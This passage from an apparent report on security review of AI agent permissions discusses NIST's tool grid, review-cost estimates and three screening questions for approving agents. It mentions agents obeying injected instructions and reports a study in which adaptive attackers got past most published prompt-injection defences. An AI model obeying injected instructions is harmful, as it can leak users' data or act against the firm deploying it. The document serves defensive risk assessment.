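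NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from August 2025, reports on a workshop of about 140 experts. It includes a grid that sorts tools by their permissions (read-only, constrained write or write) and by whether their environment is trusted. Web research agents appear under read-only access to an untrusted environment. Including the environment is an improvement on "read-only" alone, and NIST notes that risk depends on how someone deploys a tool, but the grid doesn't cover what tools do together.

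NIST also plans two sets of security controls for agents, one for single agents and one for groups. In October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed both as proposed, and the only outline available for download there was for predictive AI.

Categories are useful for tracking trends across a market. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sorted 177,436 agent tools into those that perceive, reason or act, and found that the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% between late 2024 and early 2026. But these categories would mislead a reviewer deciding whether to approve the staff assistant, because all three of its tools only perceive.

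### Effects that nobody listed, and attacks that may never come

People can forget effects when they write the list. Experienced mechanics underestimated causes that a diagram left out, and security reviewers probably do the same. A second person can write their own list before seeing the first, and trials in a copy of the system can reveal effects that neither person expected. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. That rule keeps far-fetched attacks out of the register, but it also excludes any attack that nobody has yet demonstrated, so a firm that follows it should also accept evidence from its own trials.

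A reachable loss may be very unlikely, and a reviewer who treated every reachable loss as urgent would soon have a queue as long as the one the labels were meant to shorten. The closure is the same whether an agent obeys every injected instruction or one in a million, so the review entry records likelihood separately, with the evidence for it.

A defence that blocks a fixed set of attacks may fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Willison describes an October 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their methods in response to the results. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Today's models are harder to steer than those of 2025, so the percentages may not carry over. A reviewer therefore needs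 to know whether the testers could adapt their attacks. If they couldn't, a low success rate is a weak reason to leave a dangerous combination in place.

### What a full review costs

The premise that this analysis is practical for firms has the least evidence. Doshi and colleagues, Khoo and colleagues and Meta give no figures for how long reviews take, how many false alarms reviewers handle or how many incidents the work prevents. Both GovTech examples are hypothetical agents, and the calendar agent exists only as a formal model.

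The framework's counts allow a rough estimate of review time. If rating one risk takes five minutes, rating 38 risks takes just over three hours. Forty agents with that many risks would take about 127 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's time. Copying ratings between similar agents would shorten this, but adopting the controls would take additional time.

False alarm rates in automated scans vary widely. At the rate Wang and colleagues found for combinations of skills, a reviewer would read between five and six flagged matches for each real risk. Nearly all the tool chains that Zha and colleagues checked were real, but each chain stayed within one server. A firm that connects tools from many suppliers should expect a rate closer to the one Wang and colleagues found.

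Reviewers' time may be the smaller part of the cost. Let *c* be the cost of the extra review, *u* the cost of the restrictions to employees, *L* the loss from a leak and *d* the fall in its yearly probability. The review pays for itself in a year if

*d* × *L* > *c* + *u*.

Suppose an hour of anyone's time costs $60, the review takes six hours and a leak would cost $400,000. The review costs $360, so it would pay for itself by lowering the probability of a leak by 0.09 percentage points. But if a restriction makes 200 employees each lose a minute a week pasting addresses, that costs another $9,200 over 46 weeks, and the probability has to fall by about 2.4 percentage points to cover both costs. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a firm worried about cost should look for restrictions that employees hardly notice, such as blocking outside images, before it tries to save reviewers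 a few hours.

Firms already seem to feel this burden. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose defining an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio blamed friction, saying that firms don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes".

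The survey also found that only 49% of respondents could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest would have trouble measuring whether a better review had prevented anything. A firm could test whether full reviews help by giving them to some requests and its usual review to others, recording the hours each takes, and having someone who doesn't know which review each approved agent received check the agents for dangerous combinations.

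### When a short review is enough

Most requests probably don't deserve a morning of anyone's time. A reviewer can safely stop early if the firm could tolerate the worst that the agent's access allows. Three questions settle that:

1. Would it matter if everything the agent can read became public?
2. Would it matter if the agent changed, deleted or spent everything it can?
3. Would it matter if someone believed a false answer from it?

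If the answer to all three questions is no, the reviewer records the answers and approves the agent. "Don't know" counts as yes. The questions cover everything the agent can reach from the machine and account it runs on, so the reviewer has to check both, even in a short review. An agent on a developer's laptop will nearly always fail because it can reach the files and logins there.

A menu assistant that reads the canteen's published menu from an isolated machine with no credentials would pass review in a few minutes, unless employees with allergies rely on it. The staff assistant fails the first question because of the mailbox. An unrestricted shell might pass if it runs on a machine that holds nothing of value and can't reach any other system, even though it wouldn't fit any permission category that implies safety.

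The firm can also skip the full review if the new agent has only tools, credentials and data that a single approved agent already has, with the same model, users, limits and safeguards. For example, a department could get the approved staff assistant without `read_wiki` the same day. Adding the assistant to a group chat would require a full review, because that changes who sees the answers.
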